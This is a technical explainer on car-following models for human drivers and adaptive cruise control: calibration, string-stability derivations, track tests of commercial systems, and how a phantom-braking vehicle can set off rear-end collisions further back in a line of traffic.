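Yet adding a reaction time to a car-following model barely improves its fit to ordinary driving. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (Kesting and Treiber, 2008) reports this result for recorded trips and concludes that drivers make up for their reaction time by anticipating. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing tested this in simulation in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*. They put 100 identical cars behind a leader that slowed gently from 15.3 to 14 m/s. The disturbance died out for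 reaction times up to 0.8 seconds when drivers watched only the car directly ahead, and up to 1.3 seconds when they watched the five cars ahead. Adding a realistic delay of about one second to the IDM or a similar model, without anticipation, makes the simulated cars collide.

The errors from omitting reaction delay and anticipation partly cancel, but probably not equally for every car. In phantom braking on an open road, the first follower has nothing to anticipate, so a model without delay is likely to make that driver respond too early and too gently. The fourth driver back may see the misled vehicle slow down before the third car does, in which case the model will make the fourth driver respond too late.

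The equations also leave out brake lights. The modelled driver responds to a difference in speed, which takes time to build up. Half a second into the running example, the misled vehicle has lost 1.7 m/s and the IDM driver is braking at only 0.5 m/s². A real driver who has noticed the brake lights may already have lifted off the accelerator. But brake lights don't show how hard the car ahead is braking, so some drivers will brake more than they need to. Leaving brake lights out could therefore bias the results in either direction.

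A model driver always looks at the road, so the model leaves out inattentive drivers, who respond worst. Motorway recordings can't easily fill this gap. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) also uses driving-simulator data because its motorway data contain no direct measure of distraction. Leaving out inattention matters a great deal when estimating collisions, though it may not matter much when estimating the average slowdown.

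The IDM also has no upper limit on braking. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, explain how this keeps the model free of accidents. If a driver approaching a stationary obstacle needs to brake at a steady 4 m/s² to stop in time, twice the comfortable rate of 2 m/s², the IDM driver brakes about twice as hard as necessary, at 8 m/s², and so gets the situation back under control. The rule describes a cautious driver well until the braking exceeds what tyres can do. In the model, a follower only 15 metres behind the misled vehicle when that vehicle suddenly loses 6.7 m/s would brake at 49 m/s², five times the acceleration of gravity.

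An IDM simulation with no collisions is weak evidence that the situation was safe. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018) compared five models on data from everyday driving. The IDM had the smallest errors overall and never collided, while three of the others did. That is a good reason to use it for ordinary following, but it avoids collisions partly because its equation doesn't limit how hard the car can brake. Capping the braking at about 8 m/s² on a dry road makes the model more realistic and allows it to crash. Even then, Kesting and colleagues warn that collisions in models of this kind have no explanatory or predictive power, because the models assume rational drivers.

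The ACC model has a similar problem with delay. If it leaves delay out, it is likely to understate how much the slowdown grows. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reviews one field test in which ACC response times were comparable to human ones, and another in which long delays made a line of four vehicles unstable. These results cast doubt on the earlier argument in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics* that car-following models may describe ACC better than they describe humans, because an ACC controller responds almost at once.

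### Fitting a model to real drivers

Calibration means choosing a model's parameter values by matching the model to recorded driving. Kesting and Treiber used three recordings, each 250 to 400 seconds long, made in 1995 by a car with a forward radar on a one-lane road in Stuttgart. For each recording, they started a simulated follower at the real car's gap and speed and let it follow the recorded movements of the car ahead. A search algorithm adjusted the five IDM parameters to minimise the difference between the simulated and real gaps.

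The model was matched to gaps rather than speeds because a model that is slightly too slow for a long time has only a small speed error, while its gap error keeps growing. Matching the gap also keeps the average speed right.

The remaining errors were between 11% and 29%. Kesting and Treiber applied the parameter values from one recording to the others and concluded that much of the error came from drivers varying their behaviour from one moment to the next, rather than from differences between drivers. A model with fixed parameters cannot remove that part of the error.

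Calibration can't reliably recover a driver's preferred speed from a recording in which the driver never gets near it. In two of the three recordings, the fitted value rose to about 70 m/s (250 km/h), the highest the search allowed. Those drivers were in traffic the whole time, so the data contained almost no information about the speed they wanted. The preferred speed has a large effect on the starting gap in the running example, so a motorway estimate that uses parameters from congested city traffic may depend heavily on a value the data never determined.

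The fitted parameters also depend on the fitting method. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) fitted the IDM to one recording in two ways. Matching the acceleration at each moment gave $a = 0.52$ and $b = 1.47$ m/s², while matching the gap over the whole trip gave $a = 1.39$ and $b = 0.65$ m/s². With the full set of parameters from the first fit, a driver travelling at 10 m/s behind a car that suddenly loses 3 m/s brakes at 2.3 m/s². With those from the second, the driver brakes at 4.4 m/s². The study found that measures based on the gap are generally more robust.

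For ACC, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues ran 18 tests in which a lead car drove a fixed speed pattern and the ACC car followed. They fitted the model to the first half of each pattern and checked it on the second half, where the average speed error was 0.22 m/s at the shortest following setting and 0.30 m/s at the longest. The gap errors were 1.4 and 2.8 metres respectively. One pattern was a set of quick drops from 50 mph, including one of 15 mph, which is very close to the running example. The fit is therefore good evidence that the model works for this car and this kind of slowdown, but not that it works for other makes.

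Fitted values also depend on whether the leader and follower are human-driven or automated. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* fits the IDM separately for each pairing. It warns that when the human and automated values come from different roads or datasets, differences between them may partly reflect the data rather than the vehicles. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) found that most of the variety in mixed traffic comes from differences between individual vehicles rather than between human-driven and automated ones.

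One way to represent differences between drivers is to fit a separate set of parameters to each recorded trip. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) calibrates its models with one set per dataset and also with one per trip. The per-trip sets are more useful for estimating how far a slowdown travels, because an analyst can draw followers from them at random, simulate the line many times and see the spread of outcomes, including the occasional line with two short-gap drivers in a row. Each driver's parameters should stay together as a set, because drawing them separately can produce combinations that no real driver has.

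### What experiments with real lines of cars found

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2015), in *On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them*, put 25 cars in a line on a suburban road in Hefei, China, and recorded every car's position and speed ten times a second. The first driver held a set speed, and the others followed as they normally would, without overtaking.

The IDM, like most simple models, has one steady gap for each speed, but real drivers did not keep to one. In one run the second car's gap wandered between 30 and 60 metres at about 51 km/h. In another, the same car stayed less than 25 metres behind at 56 km/h. When the leader aimed for 60 km/h, the line was 1,121 metres long at one point in one run and 644 metres long in another, at about the same average speed.

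This can change an estimate substantially. If each car takes up 5 metres, those lengths leave average gaps of about 42 and 22 metres. With the IDM values from the running example, a sudden 6.7 m/s drop in the speed of the car ahead at 60 km/h makes the driver behind brake at 1.7 m/s² at the longer gap and about 9 m/s² at the shorter one. The same drivers on the same road could therefore handle a phantom braking event easily in one run and barely avoid a collision in the next. Calculating the starting gap from the model hides this variation, so it is better to use measured gaps.

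The other difference is in how slowdowns grow. Jiang and colleagues found that the variation in each car's speed over time rose steadily or quickly along the first cars and then levelled off. In the IDM and several similar models, it rises slowly at first and then faster. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) reports the same levelling-off in recordings of ordinary US motorway traffic, so it doesn't come only from the experimental setting.

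An analyst who tunes the IDM to match the 25th car will therefore tend to underestimate the slowdown of the cars in between, while tuning it to match the first few cars will tend to overestimate the slowdown far back. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the real pattern with a model in which drivers ignore changes in the gap when the speed difference is small and the gap is neither very short nor very long. *Improved 2D Intelligent Driver Model simulating synchronized flow and evolution concavity* (2016) also reproduced it, using a modified IDM.

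None of the 25-car runs exceeded 60 km/h, well below the 90 km/h in the running example. A test with three cars on a ring motorway showed the same wandering gaps at higher speeds, but three cars are too few to show how a slowdown grows along a line. Versions of the IDM with random variation could represent the wandering directly, but *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) describes methods for calibrating them as notably underdeveloped, partly because a driver's own variation is hard to separate from noise in the data.

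## Testing whether the slowdown grows along the line

A car-by-car simulation covers only one slowdown in one line of cars. In the running example, the four ACC cars with weak gains behind the misled vehicle slowed by 3.0, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.3 m/s. Four cars are too few to show whether the slowdown would keep growing. A short algebraic test determines this for a line of any length, using only the gains and the time gap.

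The test is for string stability, which requires every small change in the first car's speed to shrink as it passes back along the line. If any small change grows, the line is string unstable. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish this from local stability, which means that a single follower settles back to its usual speed and gap once the car ahead drives steadily again. A line of locally stable cars can still be string unstable, because each car may overshoot a little before it settles, and the next car responds to the overshoot.

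### Deriving the test

Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls smoothly around a steady value. The follower's speed soon rises and falls with the same period, but its swings may be larger or smaller. The ratio $G$ is the follower's swing divided by the leader's, so if $G$ is 1.1, the follower's swings are 10% larger. Any speed profile, including a sudden dip, can be reproduced by adding together enough oscillations with different periods, so $G$ for every period describes the follower's response to any small disturbance.

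Let $u_l$ and $u$ be the departures of the leader's and follower's speeds from the steady speed. The gap changes at the rate $u_l - u$, so differentiating the linear ACC equation once removes both the gap and the jam distance:

$$\ddot{u} = k_1(u_l - u - \tau\dot{u}) + k_2(\dot{u}_l - \dot{u})$$

For an oscillation with angular frequency $\omega$ ($2\pi$ divided by the period in seconds), this gives the ratio that Gunter and colleagues used for their luxury electric car:

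$$G^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2 + (\tau k_1 + k_2)^2\omega^2}$$

The swing doesn't grow if the bottom of the fraction is at least as large as the top. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

$$\omega^2 \ge k_1\left(2 - \tau^2 k_1 - 2\tau k_2\right)$$

Fast oscillations always meet this condition because their $\omega$ is large. Very slow ones have $\omega$ close to zero and meet it only if the bracket is zero or negative. The line is therefore string stable when

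$$\tau^2 k_1 + 2\tau k_2 \ge 2$$

A longer time gap helps keep the line stable, and so does a stronger response to either the gap or the relative speed. The stability condition does not depend on the jam distance or the speed of the traffic, so in this model an ACC line that is unstable at 25 m/s is equally unstable at 10 m/s.

### A worked example

Wang and colleagues adapted the values $k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.10$ and $\tau = 2.5$ seconds from measurements of a real car. They changed the measured values for illustration, so these don't describe any ACC system on sale. With these values, the first term is $6.25 \times 0.05 = 0.31$ and the second is $2 \times 2.5 \times 0.10 = 0.50$. The sum is 0.81, well below 2, so the line is unstable.

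By the inequality for $\omega$, oscillations here grow unless $\omega^2$ is at least $0.05 \times (2 - 0.81) = 0.059$, so those with periods longer than about 26 seconds grow and faster ones shrink. Growth is greatest at a period of about 37 seconds, where $G$ is 1.21. Over seven followers, an oscillation with that period grows by a factor of $1.21^7$, or about 3.8, so a swing of 1 m/s in the first car becomes 3.8 m/s in the eighth.

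With the same gains, the line would need a time gap of 4.6 seconds to be stable. At 25 m/s that is 116 metres plus the jam distance, and other drivers would soon move into the space. Raising $k_2$ from 0.10 to 0.34 would stabilise the line without lengthening the gap, at least for a car that responds without delay.

The next table applies the same formulas to the ACC cars from the running example.

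| ACC car | $\tau^2k_1 + 2\tau k_2$ (stable from 2) | Oscillations grow if the period is longer than | Worst growth per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.81 | 26 s | 1.21 |
| Weak gains | 0.35 | 35 s | 1.41 |
| Measured electric car, shortest setting | 0.48 | 18 s | 1.14 |
| Measured electric car, longest setting | 0.95 | 53 s | 1.05 |

The left side of the condition shows whether a line is unstable, but not how fast a disturbance grows. The car with weak gains and the electric car at its shortest setting have similar left-side values, yet the worst growth is 41% per car for one and 14% for the other. Estimating how far a slowdown will travel therefore also requires $G$.

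The table also explains the odd sequence in the running example. The misled vehicle loses and regains its speed in less than nine seconds, so much of the dip consists of fast oscillations, which the weak ACC cars damp. The slower oscillations grow as they pass from car to car. Between the third and fourth followers, the dip grew by only about 10%, far below the worst case of 41%, which applies to a steady oscillation with a period of 53 seconds. The growth per car should increase further back, as the slower oscillations make up more of the remaining dip.

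### The same test for human drivers

The derivation works for any car-following model, provided the disturbance is small enough that the follower responds in proportion to it. Korbmacher and colleagues give the general form:

$$b^2 - c^2 \ge 2a$$

Here, measured around steady driving, $a$ is the change in the follower's acceleration per metre of extra gap, $b$ is the change per m/s of its own speed, and $c$ is the change per m/s of the leader's speed. For the linear ACC model, $a = k_1$, $b = -(\tau k_1 + k_2)$ and $c = k_2$, and substituting these gives the condition above.

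For the IDM driver in the running example, the left side is 0.116 at 25 m/s and the right side is 0.053, so the line is stable. This agrees with the shrinking slowdowns in the simulated line of IDM drivers. At 10 m/s the left side is 0.307 and the right side is 0.323, so the line is barely unstable, and the worst oscillation grows by only about 0.1% per car. Unlike the linear ACC car, the IDM driver has to be tested at each speed of interest.

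### Track tests of commercial ACC

The best-known test of real systems is *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019). The researchers drove more than 1,200 miles with seven ACC cars from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. In each run, a lead car drove a set speed pattern and an ACC car followed it at its shortest or longest following setting. The researchers fitted the linear model, with a delay added to the readings of the car ahead, to each of the 14 combinations of car and setting, and found that all 14 were string unstable.

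None came close to the threshold. Their fitted gains and time gaps give values from 0.30 to 0.90 in the simple test. The illustrative value of 0.81 is therefore near the better end of the real range, largely because it uses a time gap of 2.5 seconds, longer than any the researchers measured (0.5 to 2.1 seconds).

The simple test also makes these cars look more stable than they are because it ignores the delay, which was fitted at between 0.15 and 0.99 seconds. For slow oscillations, a one-second delay has almost the same effect on stability as shortening the time gap by one second. It lowers the illustrative car's value from 0.81 to 0.41. For the full-size sedan at its shortest setting, the fitted delay of 0.95 seconds raises the largest growth factor per car from 1.13 to 1.28. Over seven followers, an oscillation would then grow to 5.6 times its original size instead of 2.4 times.

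The researchers then put seven of these sedans in a line, all at the shortest setting, behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last car lost 25 mph and fell below its ACC's minimum operating speed of 25 mph, so the system handed control back to the driver. Korbmacher and colleagues give the final disturbance as 19 mph, but that is the amount added to the original 6. Over the seven followers, the speed drop grew from 6 to 25 mph, an average factor of 1.23 per car.

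The fitted model understated this slowdown. In simulation, the last sedan slowed only to a little under 34 mph, and its ACC would have stayed on. The model reproduced the two-car tests well, with typical speed errors of a few tenths of a metre per second, but its errors were largest in the tests with sudden dips. Small errors in one car's response multiply along a line, so a model that fits one follower well may still predict the seventh poorly.

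The results also varied a lot between models. In simulations of the mid-size SUV at its shortest setting, lines of more than four cars failed because either a car became too slow for its ACC or a gap closed completely. The hybrid hatchback had neither problem in lines of 15. Most models amplified the slowdown more at the shortest setting than at the longest, but the setting made almost no difference for one compact SUV.

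### Newer evidence

Tests by other groups mostly agree. Two campaigns in 2019 tested five ACC cars on the AstaZero track in Sweden and ten on the ZalaZONE track in Hungary. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) reanalysed the data and found the ACC lines unstable. Korbmacher and colleagues report response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds for the cars tested in Sweden, longer than for the sedan above. *openACC* (2020), which describes a public database including tests of 11 ACC cars, also questions whether they can ensure string stability. The main disagreement is about long time gaps. Korbmacher and colleagues report that longer settings promoted stability in the openACC data, whereas Gunter and colleagues found even the longest settings unstable.

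Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that ACC systems in commercial cars were still not string stable, because manufacturers favour a smooth, comfortable ride and accept slow responses. Most of the track evidence behind this conclusion comes from cars built before 2020, and ACC software may have changed since. The result is therefore firm for cars of that age but only a reasonable guess for a 2026 model.

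The newest road data show much milder growth. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* uses recordings that include Waymo and other automated vehicles as well as commercial ACC. At 10 m/s, between 57% and 67% of followers amplified some oscillation, but for nine in ten the largest growth factor was below about 1.07 per car. At 30 m/s, only 14% to 24% amplified any oscillation. In simulated lines of 100 vehicles at 10 m/s, oscillations in the least favourable mixes grew by a factor of about 3.5 from the first car to the last, roughly the growth that the illustrative ACC line reaches in seven followers. The factor was 1.4 at 20 m/s and below 1.05 at 30 m/s.

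The periods differ even more than the growth rates. At 20 m/s, a typical unstable line in this study amplified only oscillations with periods longer than about nine and a half minutes. A phantom braking event that is over in ten seconds contains very little oscillation at such long periods.

Part of the difference is probably real, because the eight-car line used consumer cars at their shortest following setting rather than robotaxis. But the study may also understate growth, because it fitted the IDM, which has no response delay, to clips only four seconds long. In the sedan's fitted model, the delay accounts for most of the growth. The track tests are the better guide for consumer ACC at short settings. No comparable track tests exist for robotaxis, so the road data are the best available, but they should be treated as a low estimate.

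The evidence conflicts on whether an unstable ACC line is worse than a line of human drivers. In *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, 87.5% of the estimates for manual driving in the Swedish tests were on the stable side. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compared the recorded line of 25 human drivers in Hefei with a simulated ACC line using parameters that Gunter and colleagues had fitted. The human line formed no bands of slow traffic, whereas the simulated one formed six. However, the comparison is between real drivers and a model, and speed variation did increase along the Hefei line before levelling off. Korbmacher and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the small fluctuations of 22 human drivers on a circular track were enough to cause a traffic jam.

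Other results favour ACC. *Understanding Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles and Its Traffic-level Impact* (2024) simulated lines of 20 vehicles with models fitted to both human and ACC driving, and found that disturbances became smaller at medium and high speeds as the share of ACC cars increased. Gunter and colleagues warn that their tests did not include human drivers and that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than they do. An estimate for a particular road should therefore come from running the test on both kinds of follower at the speed in question, not from assuming that either is the stable baseline.

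### When a car's measurements are always a little wrong

So far the perception error has been a brief event that makes the misled vehicle brake, but an error can also last. For example, a sensor might consistently read distances 20% too long. The vehicle then follows badly all the time instead of braking unnecessarily. The error changes how the vehicle passes on a slowdown that reaches it, but doesn't start one.

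Wang and colleagues describe such errors with two numbers. The vehicle registers the gap as $(1+\delta_1)s$ and the relative speed as $(1+\delta_2)\Delta v$, so $\delta_1 = 0.2$ means that distances read 20% too long, and $\delta_2 = -0.2$ means that speed differences read 20% too small. Repeating the derivation with these readings gives

$$\tau^2 k_1 + 2\tau k_2(1+\delta_2) \ge 2(1+\delta_1)$$

Reading distances too long raises the right side and makes the condition harder to meet, because a car that overestimates its gap follows more closely. With Wang and colleagues' jam distance of 21.5 metres, the illustrative car keeps a gap of 84 metres at 25 m/s. If it reads distances 20% too long, it keeps 70 metres and measures them as 84. This in effect cuts its true time gap from 2.5 to 2.1 seconds.

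Underestimating speed differences lowers the left side, just as a weaker gain $k_2$ would. The car brakes late, mostly in response to the shrinking gap, and then has to slow down more.

The table shows the effect on the illustrative line if every car has the same error.

| Lasting error | Left side | Needed for stability | Worst growth per car | Growth over seven cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 2.0 | 1.21 | 3.8 |
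| Distance 20% too long | 0.81 | 2.4 | 1.29 | 5.8 |
| Distance 20% too short | 0.81 | 1.6 | 1.13 | 2.3 |
| Relative speed 20% too small | 0.71 | 2.0 | 1.27 | 5.4 |
| Relative speed 20% too large | 0.91 | 2.0 | 1.16 | 2.8 |

Two of the errors make the line steadier. One of them, reading distances as too short, also means fewer cars fit on the road, because the illustrative car then keeps a distance of 105 metres instead of 84.

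The last column applies only when all seven followers share the fault, as they might after a faulty software update. If only one of them overestimates distances by 20%, the growth over seven cars at the 37-second period rises from 3.8 to 3.9, because the growth is the product of the seven cars' $G$ values and the error changes only one of them. A lasting error of this size in a single vehicle therefore has little effect on traffic far behind. The effect is greater on the vehicle itself, which has less room to stop.

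A constant offset does not affect stability. If a sensor always adds three metres to the distance, the error only shifts the jam distance, which the derivation removed. The car follows three metres too close, but it passes on slowdowns exactly as before.

### Where the test stops working

The test is exact for small disturbances in an infinitely long line of identical cars that were all driving steadily beforehand. Phantom braking on a real road meets none of these conditions.

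The linear calculation may be inaccurate for a slowdown as large as 15 mph. *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (2025) shows that it tends to overstate growth once a vehicle reaches the limits of its speed or acceleration. In one example, a fully loaded automated truck that can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s² follows a car whose acceleration swings by 3 m/s² either way. The linear formula predicts that the truck will amplify slow oscillations, but the truck can't accelerate or brake hard enough to reproduce them at that size. The truck still isn't necessarily safe, because with such weak brakes it may run out of gap.

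Large disturbances can also make the test too optimistic. Human drivers who are stable at 25 m/s may be unstable at 10 m/s, as the IDM calculation showed. If some cars in a line amplify a dip until the drivers further back slow to 10 m/s, the result for 25 m/s no longer applies to those drivers. In the eight-car test, the real line also amplified the slowdown more than the linear model did.

The length of the line matters because a slowdown can shrink over the first cars before it grows. In their earlier study, Gunter and colleagues simulated the luxury electric car behind a leader that repeated the sudden dips from their road tests. At the shortest setting, the dips grew along the whole line of 15 cars. At the longest setting, they shrank over those 15 cars and began to grow only in lines of more than about 30. Both settings fail the stability test, but someone who simulated only 15 cars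 would wrongly conclude that the longest setting was stable.

Lines of 30 cars in one lane, all following closely, are common in heavy traffic but not on a quiet motorway. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a road trial in which drivers tried to keep seven cars with ACC and lane centring together for almost 500 kilometres. Other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four of the cars became too unstable. A car that cuts in replaces one of the followers and shortens the gap behind it, so it can interrupt one disturbance and start another.

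Gaps in the traffic are easier to account for. In the running example, the misled vehicle loses about 1.2 seconds and ends up 29 metres behind where it would have been. In the linear model, $G$ is exactly 1 for an infinitely slow oscillation, so every follower also ends up 29 metres behind, however deep its dip in speed was. A driver whose gap is at least 29 metres longer than they want can therefore hold a steady speed and end the disturbance. If the line has already amplified the dip, the driver needs a somewhat longer gap, because the cars ahead temporarily fall more than 29 metres back before they recover.

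By the same calculation, the emergency stop from 25 m/s delays the misled vehicle by 19.6 seconds, leaving it 490 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. A spare gap of 29 metres is ordinary on a moderately busy motorway, but one of 490 metres is rare unless the road is empty, so several smaller gaps would together have to absorb the stop.

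## Checking whether the cars behind collide

The string stability test covers only small disturbances, so it cannot show whether any cars will collide. Checking for collisions requires a separate test based on reaction times, gaps and braking limits.

The two tests can give different results for the same car. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) modelled lines of identical cars, based on one of the seven ACC cars that Gunter and colleagues had tested, and assumed emergency brakes that respond after about 1.04 seconds and reach 0.9 g. At the car's shortest following setting, a long line would probably have a collision if its leader stopped in traffic of about 33 to 45 vehicles per kilometre of lane. At the longest setting, the probability was below one in ten billion, although the car was string unstable at both settings. Instability still affects collision risk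 because it can turn a dip in speed into a full stop farther back in the line.

### The running example

Suppose every driver follows at a time gap of 1.2 seconds, which is 30 metres at 25 m/s, and reacts after 1.5 seconds. A 1.2-second gap is ordinary in rush-hour traffic, where most drivers keep between 1 and 2 seconds.

The misled vehicle loses 6.7 m/s in two seconds, and the first follower brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by at most $6.7 \times 1.5 = 10$ metres, leaving at least 20 of the original 30. Each driver behind copies the car ahead and also loses at most 10 metres, so nobody collides, however long the line. Even if the speed drop grew to 25 mph (11.2 m/s), as it did in the eight-car track test, a driver would lose only about 17 of the 30 metres.

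Time-to-collision gives a similar result. It is lowest, at 4.7 seconds, for the first follower two seconds after the braking starts, when the gap is 23.7 metres and shrinking at 5 m/s. That is well above the 1.2 seconds at which the emergency brakes took over in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation.

### When the misled vehicle stops

Now suppose the misled vehicle brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s², which takes 78.1 metres. The first follower has those 78.1 metres plus the 30-metre gap, but uses up 37.5 metres before braking. That leaves 70.6 metres, so the first follower must brake at 4.4 m/s². The second follower has 7.5 metres less again and must brake harder still. If each driver brakes just hard enough to avoid the car ahead, the required braking $b_n$ of follower $n$ is

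$$\frac{1}{b_n} = \frac{1}{b_{n-1}} - \frac{2(r-h)}{v}$$

where $r$ is the reaction time, $h$ the time gap and $v$ the speed before braking. Here the last term is $2 \times 0.3 / 25 = 0.024$.

| Follower | Braking needed | Time-to-collision when braking starts | Surprised drivers who brake that hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 m/s² | 4.3 s | 99% |
| 2 | 5.0 m/s² | 3.8 s | 94% |
| 3 | 5.6 m/s² | 3.3 s | 76% |
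| 4 | 6.5 m/s² | 2.8 s | 35% |
| 5 | 7.7 m/s² | 2.3 s | 3% |
| 6 | 9.4 m/s² | 1.9 s | practically none |

All the followers behave the same way. If their tyres allow braking at 8 m/s², the first five stop in time, but the sixth, braking at that limit, hits the fifth at 9.7 m/s (22 mph).

The tyre limit puts the crash at the sixth follower, but with human drivers it would more likely happen at the fourth or fifth. The last column uses emergency-braking tests cited in *Background and Project Objectives*, a chapter from a US research project on reconstructing crashes. Surprised drivers in those tests braked at 6.2 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s². If braking rates are normally distributed, only about a third of drivers would brake as hard as the fourth follower must.

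The table also shows a weakness of time-to-collision. The sixth driver starts braking when time-to-collision is almost two seconds but still can't stop in time, because the measure assumes that the car ahead will keep its present speed, and that car is braking at 7.7 m/s². An emergency brake set to trigger at 1.2 seconds would not have activated by then. Before the misled vehicle brakes, all the cars are travelling at the same speed, so time-to-collision is infinite for each of them, however vulnerable the line is. Time-to-collision is useful for ranking close calls after a simulation, but comparing reaction times with time gaps is a better way to predict whether a line can stop.

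### What changes the result

The idea that one vehicle can set off several collisions is an old one. *Multiple Rear-end Collisions in Freeway Traffic, Their Causes and Their Avoidance* (1970) worked through an example using aerial survey data. Two years later, Brill (1972), in *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency*, treated the problem as a running total. Adding up the equation above along the line gives the condition for a crash at follower $n$:

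$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - h_i) > \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_0} - \frac{1}{b_{max}}\right)$$

Here $b_0$ is the misled vehicle's braking and $b_{max}$ is the hardest braking available. The right side is the critical time, which is 1.56 seconds in the example. Each driver whose reaction time is 0.3 seconds longer than their gap uses up 0.3 seconds of the critical time. Five such drivers use 1.5 seconds, and a sixth brings the total to 1.8, more than the 1.56 available. A driver whose gap is longer than their reaction time reduces the total.

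| Change to the example | Critical time | First follower to crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 s | Sixth |
| Misled vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.52 s | Second |
| Wet road, 5 m/s² at most | 0.63 s | Third |
| Third follower keeps a 2.4 s gap | 1.56 s | Tenth |
| Second follower reacts after 2.4 s | 1.56 s | Third |
| Everyone keeps a 1.5 s gap | 1.56 s | None |

Whether the cars behind collide depends heavily on how hard the misled vehicle brakes. A stop at 6 m/s², the emergency stop used earlier for the speed profiles, leaves room for only one follower. A single long gap moves the crash four cars back and prevents it only if the line of cars ends first. On a real motorway the line often ends first, or there is another long gap a few cars later.

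In the slow-reaction case, the second follower reacts after 2.4 seconds and stops safely by braking at 7.7 m/s², but the third follower crashes despite being no slower to react than the others. Davis, Hourdos and Chatterjee describe a milder real case from a camera-equipped car in *Car Following, Driver Distraction, and Capacity-Reducing Crashes on Congested Freeways*. The driver had just looked down to adjust the radio when the car ahead began braking harder, at about 1.8 m/s². The driver responded 2.5 seconds later and braked at 3.3 m/s², nearly twice as hard, which left less room for any car behind.

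The risk of a collision also depends on traffic density, which determines the gaps between cars. In the model in *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways*, an average reaction time of 1.5 seconds is longer than the average time gap only between about 24 and 35 vehicles per kilometre of lane. In thinner traffic the cars are farther apart, and in a jam they move so slowly that even a short gap takes a long time to cover. The risk that a wave of stopping cars would produce a crash peaked at about 8%, at 32 vehicles per kilometre. The worked example, with 30-metre gaps and 5-metre cars, has 29 vehicles per kilometre, which is within the risky range. So although slow, dense traffic tends to amplify dips in speed more, a sudden stop is most likely to cause a crash in traffic that is dense but still moving fast.

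The example's crudest assumption is that every driver has the same reaction time. Drivers with short gaps tend to react sooner. According to the study, the average reaction time in stopping waves filmed on a Minneapolis freeway was 0.18 seconds plus 0.95 times the time gap, with a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds around that average. A driver with a 1.2-second gap would react after 1.32 seconds on average, and in a line of such average drivers, the fourteenth follower would be the first to crash.

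But the variation among drivers matters more than the average. If drivers' deviations are independent and roughly normal, the running total at the sixth follower averages 0.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3, and at least a quarter of lines would have crashed by then. An analyst should therefore simulate many lines of randomly drawn drivers and count the crashes, because simulating one line of average drivers makes the collision appear later than it often would be.

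The choice of reaction time also matters, because Brill showed that adding a fixed amount to the mean reaction time multiplies the probability of a collision. Reaction time may not even be a property of the driver. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, studied real rear-end emergencies and related drivers' braking to how the two cars were moving. A reaction time measured in gentle braking may therefore be wrong for a sudden stop.

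### Which driver caused the crash

*Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* reports a test of the running total on 51 filmed stopping waves in one lane of Interstate 94 in Minneapolis, using a version of the formula that also allows for cars travelling at different speeds. The total stayed below the critical value in all 35 waves that ended without incident. It exceeded that value in all 11 waves where a driver avoided a collision by swerving out of the lane, and in three of the five crashes. In one of the other two crashes, a driver had just changed lanes into slower traffic, and in the other, a driver seems not to have braked at all. The formula covers neither situation. These results strongly support the mechanism, but the researchers measured each driver's gap and reaction time from the same film as the outcome, and nobody can know those values in advance.

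Davis and Swenson (2006) had earlier used film to reconstruct three freeway collisions, estimating each driver's speed, gap, reaction time and braking. They then asked what would have happened if one driver had behaved differently and everything else had stayed the same. *Background and Project Objectives* gives the estimates for one of these collisions, in which seven cars were travelling in a line at 12 to 15 m/s (27 to 34 mph) and the seventh hit the sixth.

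| Car | Time gap | Reaction time | Braking needed | Actual braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 2.1 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.69 s | 1.91 s | 1.9 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3 | 2.00 s | 4.21 s | 3.5 m/s² | 3.8 m/s² |
| 4 | 1.87 s | 1.86 s | 3.9 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| 5 | 1.21 s | 1.44 s | 4.4 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| 6 | 1.17 s | 1.07 s | 5.2 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |
| 7 | 1.24 s | 1.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | 6.2 m/s² |

The third driver had the longest gap in the line and hit nobody, but took 4.2 seconds to react. That delay accounts for about three quarters of the line's running total. If the third driver had reacted within the 2.0-second gap and the others had braked only as hard as they needed to, the seventh would have had to brake at just 1.8 m/s². The seventh driver could also have prevented the crash by leaving 0.2 seconds more gap and braking just as hard.

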